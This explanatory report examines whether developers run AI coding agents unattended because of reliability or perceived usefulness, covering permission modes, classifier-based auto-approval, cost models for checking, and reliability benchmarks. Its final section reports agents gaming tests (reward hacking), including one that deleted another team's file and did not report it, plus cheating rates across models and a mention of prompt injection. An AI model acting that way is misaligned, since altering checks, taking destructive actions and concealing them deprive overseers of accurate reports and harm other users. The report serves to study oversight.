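# Does unattended use of AI agents follow their reliability or their perceived usefulness?

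## What does it mean to run an AI agent unattended?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. It can run a command and go on to the next one, whereas a chatbot can only suggest commands for a person to run. Agents spread first in software development, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and most research on how people supervise agents comes from that field.

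An AI agent runs unattended when no person approves or watches its individual actions. An unattended run may last two minutes, while a developer answers an email, or a whole night. Such runs affect oversight, which here means a person's ability to notice and stop or undo what an agent does, before, during or after the run. Losing oversight matters little if people stop watching only as agents become less likely to do harm, but if they stop for other reasons, oversight may weaken well before the agents are safe to leave alone.

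### One task, from instruction to finished change

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own tasks. One task was to move a blog's back end to PostgreSQL, a database system. Suppose a developer hands that job to an agent.

Oversight can begin before the agent receives any instruction. The developer can keep a file of standing rules in the project, forbid particular commands, or block access to some folders. These limits could let the agent rewrite the database code but not touch the live database. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, call this a priori control. Their account is based on interviews with 17 developers. Twelve of the developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft.

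The developer and agent then work out a plan together, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning. For example, the developer might reject a proposal to convert every post at once and split the job into pieces small enough to test. Some products make approval of the plan a formal step. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent normally reads files and explores but doesn't change the source code until the developer approves its plan. When approving it, the developer can choose to check each edit by hand or to let the work start in auto mode, where a software classifier vets the actions instead of a person. That choice can determine how much human attention the rest of the work gets.

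The agent installs a PostgreSQL library, rewrites the queries and runs a script that copies the old posts across. Before any of these steps, it may show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve that one action. The developer can also watch the commands as they appear and interrupt when something looks wrong, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call real-time monitoring.

Or the developer can do something else while the agent works. The participants Park and colleagues observed treated this as a separate stage from Monitor, called Wait. Some used the time to instruct another agent, and one mentioned watching YouTube. People also switch between Monitor and Wait during the same piece of work, so one session can contain both attended and unattended stretches.

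When the agent stops, the developer reviews the result by reading the diff (a display of every changed line), running the tests, and clicking around the blog. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this post hoc review. If something is wrong, the developer prompts the agent again or repairs the code by hand, and then has to review the result again.

Reviewing the code doesn't reveal everything the agent did, though. The agent might have opened a file of passwords while looking for the database login, or deleted the old database after copying it, and the diff would show neither. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore treat code review and action approval as separate checks, and they asked 203 developers about both.

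### The settings between full approval and none

Auto-approve is the general name for a range of settings that let an AI agent take actions without a permission prompt.

| Setting | What goes ahead without a prompt | Who or what decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | Reading project files and running harmless look-up commands | The person, one action at a time |
| Allow-rules | The same, plus any commands the user has listed | The person |
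| Sandbox with prompts at its edge | Routine work inside a walled-off part of the machine | The person, when the agent needs to go outside |
| Classifier (auto mode) | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever the classifier passes | The classifier; a person after repeated blocks |
| No checks | Almost everything | Nobody |

The rows do not form a simple ranking, because several of them can apply at once. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, describes two separate controls. The sandbox limits what a command can reach, such as which files it may change and whether it may use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. A developer can set the policy to "never" and either keep or remove the sandbox. Neither session will show an approval prompt, but a bad command can do far more damage without the sandbox.

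Sessions that count as manual also differ in how much their allow-rules let the agent do without approval. A rule might cover only the project's test suite, or it might cover any Python script, which allows nearly everything because a script can delete files or send data away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats rules this broad as practically equivalent to allowing any command, and auto mode suspends them.

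Auto mode replaces the person who approves the agent's actions with another AI model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system applies the user's own rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit inside the project without review, because developers can inspect such edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files the agent has read, so a persuasive justification or a planted instruction cannot directly sway the verdict.

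In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent prepares to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Claude Code goes back to prompting the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a counterpart in Codex, where a separate reviewer agent handles requests to cross the sandbox boundary while the main agent stays under the same limits as before.

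A run in auto mode with nobody watching is still unattended by the definition above, because a classifier checks the actions instead of a person. How well the classifier does this compared with a tired human answering permission prompts is an empirical question, but it does not affect whether the run is unattended.

Claude Code's most permissive mode, "bypass permissions", removes both the prompts and the classifier. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. A few safeguards remain. For example, a recognised command to delete the user's home directory still brings up a prompt in the terminal, with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software refuses the command and the agent carries on, so this safeguard is clearly designed for when the user is away.

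Users can choose only from the permission settings a vendor offers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes the commercial products as tending towards two extremes, either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that the user has little control over. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Someone who runs an agent without approving its steps may therefore have had little choice.

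### Using an agent, skipping approval, skipping review

Using an agent, letting it run unsupervised, and leaving its code unread are separate practices, and growth in one does not establish growth in the others. A developer can use an agent all day and approve every command. Another can turn off the approval prompts inside a container, then read each changed line before it reaches a live product. A third can approve every action carefully but ship the result unread, perhaps because the tests passed.

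The term "vibe coding" adds to the confusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *Let the Agent Do It?* that it originally meant delegating the implementation through prompts without directly reviewing or editing the code. This definition covers whether the user reviews the result, but not whether the agent had to ask before running commands.

Skipping approval is also not quite the same as leaving a run unattended. A developer may turn on auto-approve and still watch the run, ready to interrupt it. A run that requires approval may be formally supervised but get hardly any actual supervision, because the developer can press "yes" forty times without reading the requests.

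### Measures of autonomy and their gaps

No available measure captures all of this. Companies that sell agents hold the most detailed records, in the form of telemetry (usage data that a product collects automatically). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses several measures based on telemetry from Claude Code.

The most direct measure of unattended use is the share of sessions on full auto-approve. It shows what the user allowed, but not whether anyone was watching, whether a sandbox limited the damage, or whether a nominally manual session had allow-rules so broad that it rarely asked for approval. Its meaning also depends on the product's default settings. When Anthropic published the study in February 2026, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default and users had to turn on auto-approve deliberately. The starting mode has since changed for many users.

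Run length is the time from when an agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that several factors affect it in opposite directions. A faster model or several agents working in parallel shorten a run, while a more ambitious task lengthens it. An influx of beginners can hold the typical run length down even as experienced users let the agent run for longer. Anthropic therefore looks at the longest one in a thousand turns, which reveals something about the most ambitious uses but very little about ordinary ones. Run length is not comparable to the "hours" in results from the evaluation group METR, which measure how long a task would take a human.

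Interruptions are even harder to interpret. A low rate may mean that the agent is doing well, that nobody is watching, or that the person approves each step beforehand and has no need to interrupt. A high rate may mean that the person is watching closely or that the tasks are harder.

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic had its model Claude judge from single actions whether a human seemed to be involved. In manual checks, Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats the resulting estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. For the deployment as a whole, however, the estimates can also be too low, because a person may check the output later in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

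Surveys can cover several vendors and include questions about review. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate the autonomy they grant in each of 11 development activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They had first tried a scale based on the user's role, with levels such as approver and observer, but pilot participants found it slow and confusing. The simpler scale is easy to answer but imprecise, because one developer's 4 may be another's 2. The answers also reflect what people believe they do, and someone who has stopped reading prompts may not report that accurately.

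### Three explanations and what each predicts

The most reassuring explanation is that people stop supervising agents because the agents have proved reliable. **Reliability** means how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. If each fails on one task in ten, but one leaves a typo and the other wipes a disk, a careful user would treat them differently.

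If autonomy follows reliability, it should jump when better models arrive, fall after failures, and stay low for the kinds of work that agents do badly. Anthropic's study states part of this test, saying that run length should rise sharply with each launch if autonomy depended purely on model capability. But the lack of a sharp rise is weak evidence against reliability. Users may need weeks to notice that a new model goes wrong less often, so trust based on real experience would climb smoothly. A new model may also manage harder tasks without becoming any more predictable. Failures are a better test, because a person who is tracking reliability ought to tighten the settings after a bad one, regardless of when new models are released.

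**Perceived usefulness** is how much a person believes a tool improves their work, whether or not measurements agree. A developer might think an agent is quite likely to fail and still turn off its approval prompts, because a successful run saves an afternoon and approving each step would use up the time saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure does and how long checking takes, and people can misjudge all three.

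If perceived usefulness drives unattended use, autonomy should rise with workload, deadlines and the size of the benefit, even while users still distrust the agent. High autonomy among users who say they distrust the agent would count against the reliability explanation but wouldn't rule it out, because someone who runs a distrusted agent in a sandbox, with backups, is relying on the limits to the damage it can do.

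Many people may also never weigh whether to let an agent run unattended. After approving a hundred harmless commands, they may approve the next one out of habit. They may use a settings file shared by their team, or a product that runs commands without approval by default. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver, and that designers should not mistake it for growing trust.

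Autonomy should then rise with experience whether or not the experience was good, be similar within teams, and jump when settings change. One such change came on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had never chosen a mode should switch at once, while those who had set another default should mostly keep it. A jump only among users who had never chosen would be hard to explain by a better model or a busier month. But Anthropic justified the change with its own safety tests, so the vendor's judgment of reliability can affect how people use agents through a default, even if none of them have assessed reliability themselves.

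These influences can all operate at once, and some evidence will fit every explanation. A new release may fail less often, save more time and change a default setting, all at the same time. Experience is especially ambiguous because it teaches people where an agent goes wrong and how useful it is to them, but also makes them pay less attention to its prompts. The most informative cases are those in which only one influence changes, such as a new default with the same model, or a heavier workload with the same tool. The mix of influences may also differ from person to person. One developer may use auto mode because it is the default, another because of a deadline, and a third because six months of careful review have turned up very little to fix.

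## When does it pay to stop checking an agent?

A developer who has found very little to fix in six months of careful review still has to decide whether the next review is worth the time. A small illustrative model, with invented dollar amounts, can help with that decision.

### The break-even failure rate

Let q be the agent's failure rate, V the value of a successful run, and L the loss from a failure that nobody catches. On average, an unattended run is worth

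(1 − q)V − qL

Now suppose that checking a run costs c and catches a share d of the failures before they do any damage. A supervised run is worth

(1 − q)V − q(1 − d)L − c

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves qdL − c. The term qdL is the loss that checking prevents on an average run, so skipping the check is worthwhile when c is greater than qdL, or equivalently, when the failure rate q is below c/(dL).

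Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a developer's time, worth $10, and catches half of all failures, each of which would otherwise cost $200. Checking then pays only if the agent fails in more than 10% of runs, since 10/(0.5 × 200) = 0.1. If checking catches only a quarter of failures, this break-even rate rises to 20%. If it catches half but an uncaught failure costs $10,000, the rate falls to 0.2%. An agent that fails in 5% of runs is therefore reliable enough to leave unchecked when a failure costs $200, but fails at 25 times the break-even rate when a failure costs $10,000.

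The 20% figure means that people who check badly have a sound economic reason to stop, although they might gain more by learning to check better.

V, the value of a success, drops out of the comparison because in this model the agent succeeds equally often whether or not anyone is checking. Checking takes some time and prevents some losses, and neither amount depends on V. Saving a whole afternoon is therefore not a reason to stop approving every step, though it may seem like one. V does matter when deciding whether to use the agent at all. The table assumes that the alternative is to leave the job undone, at a value of zero.

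| Loss from an uncaught failure | Share of failures caught | Leave unattended below | Supervise up to, if V = $60 | Supervise up to, if V = $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1/2 | 10% | 31% | 50% |
| $200 | 1/4 | 20% | 24% | 41% |
| $10,000 | 1/2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Doubling V makes it worthwhile to run a much less reliable agent, but only under supervision. It doesn't change how reliable an agent must be before supervision can stop.

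Usefulness can even be a reason to check more. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check. A worker who detects an error redoes the task and may still earn the value of a success, V, so V no longer cancels out of the break-even. If a repair costs $20 and always works, the break-even error rate in the $200 example is 8.3% when V is $60 and 6.7% when V is $120. Checking therefore pays at a lower error rate when the work is more valuable, but the usefulness explanation requires more valuable work to be checked less.

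Checking is also rarely all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search, in which the chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Checking is no longer worthwhile when the error rate falls below a threshold, which is the average time needed to find an error divided by the time saved by catching it (the later cleanup time minus the repair time). If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten minutes and cleaning up after a missed one takes ten hours, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. This is essentially c/(dL) applied to the first minute of checking.

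Above the threshold, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal length of time lets 0.85% of results through with an error, however good or bad the AI is. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking, so the quality of the finished work stays the same. The share would drift if the search had a different shape from the one assumed. Still, the result implies that even perfectly informed people would check less as agents improved, well before they stopped checking altogether.

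### What ten minutes of attention costs

Reviews can take far longer than ten minutes. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review an AI's work and 404 minutes to do a task themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts, but only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster after counting the time an expert needed to review its work and redo whatever fell short. The average review cost $86. If an agent fails 10% of the time and reviewers catch half the failures, a review at that price pays only if an uncaught failure costs more than $1,720.

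Checking costs even more when a person can run several agents at once. Suppose a developer has an hour and a long list of tasks. Launching an agent and collecting its result takes five minutes, and checking takes ten more, so the hour allows four checked runs or twelve unchecked ones. Let V be $60, L $200, d one half and q 12%. A check then prevents $12 of losses on average, so it would pay if ten minutes of the developer's time were worth $10. But the developer could use those ten minutes for two more unchecked runs, worth $28.80 each before counting the developer's time, so a check actually costs $57.60. Over the hour, twelve unchecked runs bring in about $346, while four checked runs, worth $40.80 each, bring in about $163.

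This brings V back into the decision, since the successes of those other runs are part of what the developer gives up by checking. Running unattended wins when two extra runs are worth more than the losses that one check prevents:

2[(1 − q)V − qL] > qdL

The break-even failure rate is now 2V/(2V + 2L + dL), or 19% when V is $60 and 32% when V is $120. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but the developer can rationally stop checking it at a much higher failure rate when V is $120. The unattended hour also does more damage, because at a 12% failure rate it produces an average of 1.44 uncaught failures, compared with 0.24 in the supervised hour.

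This holds only when there is a queue of worthwhile tasks and a person's time is the bottleneck. A developer with only four tasks gains nothing from being able to launch twelve, and the cost of a check falls back to $10. That may still be the usual situation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex usage, found fairly little parallel use among individual and organisational customers, but a great deal among OpenAI's own staff. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the top 1% of daily users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Nobody can watch that much work closely, whatever its failure rate. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes review time as already scarce in large codebases before agents began submitting changes.

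When attention is scarce, the loss from checking one agent depends on what every other agent needs at that moment. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this for agents that need a person to answer questions. They compare the loss when two tasks share one person with the loss when each task has the person to itself, and call the difference the "pairwise price of shared attention". They also prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always pick the best question to answer first. The person in their model always answers correctly, so the loss includes delay and interruption but not missed errors.

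*Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code review, where time spent rechecking a reliable module can't be spent on a fragile one. But the best use of that time depends on the size of the potential loss as well as the failure rate. If a check catches half of failures, it prevents an average of $12 in losses on a run with a 12% failure rate and a $200 loss, and $100 on a run with a 2% failure rate and a $10,000 loss. A developer with time to check only one should check the second, even though it fails less often.

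Time pressure can also push people into delegating work they would rather do themselves. When Huang and colleagues limit the worker's time, some workers switch straight from doing the task by hand to delegating it without checking the result. They no longer have time to do the task themselves, and they are too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort.

### Mistaken beliefs and other people's losses

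Users decide whether to check an agent based on the failure rates and losses they expect, which may be far from the measured ones. Suppose the agent on the $200 job fails 15% of the time, but its user thinks it fails 5% of the time. The user expects the check to prevent $5 of losses on average, but it actually prevents $15. Skipping the check saves the user $10, so they lose $5 overall.

Lijo finds that underestimating an AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. With the numbers above and an AI that errs far more often than the threshold, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once later clean-up is counted. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs drafted by another AI. When the reviewer's instructions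 understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

Overrating the agent's usefulness doesn't affect the decision to check when attention is plentiful, because V cancels out. With parallel agents, it can lose money. Suppose the agent fails 25% of the time, and the developer thinks a success is worth $120 when it is worth $60. Each unattended run appears to gain $40 but loses $5 on average. The developer runs twelve in an hour, expecting to gain $480, and loses $60. Four checked runs would have gained $80. The developer is right about the failure rate and the cost of failure, so the mistake comes entirely from overrating the agent's usefulness.

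Even a user who gets every number right may stop checking sooner than is good for everyone else. Suppose that $50 of the $200 loss falls on the developer and $150 on colleagues or customers. The break-even failure rate is 40% if the developer counts only the $50, but 10% if they count the full loss. At any rate in between, the developer gains by skipping the check and the group as a whole loses. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes, but whoever relies on the figures bears the consequences.

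Huang and colleagues describe a similar conflict between a worker and an employer. The employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so delegating a task to an AI can benefit the worker but hurt the employer. A more capable AI can worsen this problem among workers who are poor at checking, because they are tempted to delegate tasks they would have done better themselves.

An employer could try to get workers to check more by penalizing them for defects. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, prove that a worker will do the socially best amount of checking if the expected penalty for a defect equals the damage it does to others. If audits find one defect in ten, the $150 of outside damage requires a fine of $1,500. For $10,000 of damage, the fine would be $100,000. The theorem holds only if the employer can collect the fine, and few employees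 could pay that much.

Economists disagree about how easily a whole market can correct too little checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that automation is getting cheaper much faster than verification, so firms will find it profitable to deploy agents they cannot afford to check and will pass the risk on to others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) also models a loss that spreads across firms, but finds that more verification by everyone does not necessarily make people better off. In that model, AI agents divert computing power to tasks of their own, and they divert less when useful work is more profitable. Verification makes firms more productive, which raises wages and lowers the profit from useful AI work, so agents divert more and part of the benefit is lost. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity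 to verification can still help. Pinter's agents weigh profits against their own goals, which is very different from a developer skipping a code review, but the result is a reason not to assume that a shared loss always justifies more checking.

### Where a single failure rate breaks down

A single q and L describe an agent poorly when most of its failures are minor but a few are ruinous. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of runs, at a cost of $200 each time. A check that catches half of the failures prevents $5 of expected losses per run, so it isn't worth doing if it costs $10. Now add a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 million loss. The failure rate rises only to 5.01%, but the check now prevents another $50 of expected losses per run. About 90% of developers would complete 1,000 runs without the $1 million loss, and skipping the checks would seem to have worked. A firm that could not survive that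 loss should be willing to pay even more for the check than the $55 it saves on average.

For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break constraints separately from how much harm results. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Aviation regulators likewise set a separate target for catastrophes of one per billion flight hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, although graders put about 3% of GPT-5's failures in that category.

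It can take many checks to show that an agent is safe to leave alone. By Lijo's calculation, a worker needs 352 consecutive error-free checks to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, assuming the checks would have found every error. If checks catch only some errors, the simple model requires roughly 3L/c clean checks, where L is the loss from a failure and c is the cost of a check. At $10 a check, that is 60 checks for the $200 job and 3,000 for the $10,000 one, so the evidence costs about three times the loss from a single failure. An update to the agent may also make that evidence obsolete. Checking a random sample of runs is a cheaper way to keep it current. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers this option for an employer whose workers use AI, with the drawback that workers may cut corners when a check is unlikely.

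Checking may also become more expensive and less effective as agents improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. If an agent's failure rate falls from 18% to 15% while the share of failures caught drops from a half to a quarter, the break-even failure rate on the $200 job rises from 10% to 20%. The developer then has reason to stop checking, mainly because checking catches a smaller share of failures.

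When agents' failures happen together, checking can become either more or less worthwhile. Suppose ten agents share a model and a misleading instruction, so that either all of them fail or none do, with a 5% failure rate and a $200 loss per failed run. An error found in one run warns the developer about all ten, so a single $10 check prevents $50 of losses, compared with $5 if we count only the run checked. If nobody checks, the developer faces a 5% chance of losing $2,000, and perhaps more if the same few people have to repair everything. However, Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI that verifies another AI can have the same blind spots, in which case it will catch fewer of the failures that matter than its general record suggests.

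For irreversible actions, d can count only the failures that someone catches in time. Reading the diff afterwards may catch a bug before release, but it won't restore a deleted database or recall an email. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that rollback may be impossible after an irreversible action. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to check each action rather than each run. Suppose a run contains 40 actions, two of them irreversible, and each approval prompt takes 15 seconds to answer. Approving all 40 costs $10 of the developer's time, and approving only the two costs 50 cents. If those two approvals catch half of the $10,000 mistakes, they pay for themselves at any failure rate above 0.01%.

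Mistakes that surface months later add to L and also distort the user's estimate of q. Other work may come to depend on the error, and the person who has to fix it may not be the one who skipped the check. Catalini and colleagues make the cost of verification proportional to the delay before the outcome is known, so that cost is highest where experience accumulates most slowly. Suppose an agent fails 15% of the time, but half of its failures stay hidden for six months. A developer who keeps careful count for the first three months will estimate a failure rate of 7.5%, which is below the 10% break-even, and will stop checking on what looks like good evidence.

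## How reliable are agents, and can users tell?

Most published test results report accuracy, which leaves out much of what a person needs to know before letting an agent run unattended. These results are therefore of limited help to a developer whose own count misses hidden failures.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed in 30 of the 50 runs. Agent A succeeds every time on six tasks and never on the other four. Agent B succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but only A's user soon learns which tasks not to delegate, because B may fail at any of them.

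Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A's average is 1, and agent B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. The measure also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run still averages 0.2. The version of the paper published at ICML 2026 corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure.

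Researchers compare the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts (pass@k) with the share it completes every time (pass^k). If agent A always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 60%. If agent B instead has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task, it will succeed at least once in five attempts on 99% of tasks (1 − 0.4⁵) but in all five on only 8% (0.6⁵). A high pass@k is useful to someone who can review several attempts and keep a good one. A job that runs unattended every night needs a high pass^k, and even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting through five nights without a failure (0.9⁵). Princeton's *Key Findings*, the research team's own summary, describes the gap between the two measures as substantial for every model tested.

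Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study, which fall under four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in their order, and in time and cost | Little improvement; small models often do as well as large ones |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats, but many still stumble over rewording |
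| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches the success rate better; separation is mixed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how much harm results | Far fewer violations, with rare severe ones remaining |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

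That result is good evidence that agents are still erratic, but weaker evidence that leaving one unattended is as risky as it was two years ago, because the overall score omits safety, where the newest models have improved markedly. The score also falls when an agent takes different steps to the right answer each time, which may not matter to a developer who only wants the tests to pass. The team also ran each benchmark with a single set-up of its own, not with Claude Code or Codex.

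The mixed record on predictability is probably the most serious problem for users deciding which runs to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 70% of the time, but its reports don't help users find the failures. For that, users need high discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than older ones. Asking the agent how sure it is may therefore be a poor way to decide what to review.

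Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is pointless because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Still, the objection has some force here, because a more accurate agent fails less often, which reduces the expected loss from skipping a check even if the remaining failures are just as unpredictable.

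They also argue that automation needs a higher standard than assisted work. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This is too blunt as a general rule, since a 10% failure rate is the break-even point for the $200 job in the previous section and 50 times too high for the $10,000 one. They also observe that coding assistants were widely adopted despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed their output. That adoption is no evidence that the same agent is fit to work without review, and its user can remove the review by changing a setting.

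### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

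An agent's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR assessed in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Headlines usually quote the longer figure, but few people would leave a job running overnight with only a 50% chance of success. The $200 job needs a success rate of at least 90%. If GPT-5's curve keeps its shape for shorter tasks, its 90% horizon is about nine minutes and its 99% horizon is about 30 seconds.

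That last number is an extrapolation and deserves little weight. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Failing one of METR's tasks also doesn't necessarily mean causing serious harm. If an agent gives up after an hour and leaves the files unchanged, it has failed, but its user may have lost only an hour.

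Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model could already do nearly all of the test's tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

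METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

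METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, agents are becoming more reliable on any given task. Starting from GPT-5's curve, one doubling of the horizon would cut the failure rate on a 25-minute task from 20% to about 12%, and a second doubling would cut it to about 7%. But a user who responds to each doubling by delegating tasks twice as long would still see a 20% failure rate. Failure rates can therefore fall on fixed tests without falling for users, depending on how much longer the tasks they delegate become.

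METR's data on consistency are also somewhat reassuring. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the formula above, its outcome consistency is at least two thirds, much nearer to agent A's than to agent B's. A developer who has given an agent the same kind of job before may therefore know fairly well what to expect, but can't yet tell which third a new kind of job belongs to.

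### How often do agents cheat?

Some failures look like successes. An agent that can't fix a bug might alter the test that detects it, and the developer would see the test pass. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases like this, where an agent satisfies whatever scores its work without doing the job properly.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked for more free space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

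| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so a repeat of the test could easily change the order near the top of the table, but not the gap between top and bottom. The 25 scenarios also aren't a random sample of anyone's work, so the rate of cheating a user sees with Opus 5.5 may differ from 4.1%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

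The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, where a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. A user who picked an agent for its low cheating rate could get one that is easier to hijack.

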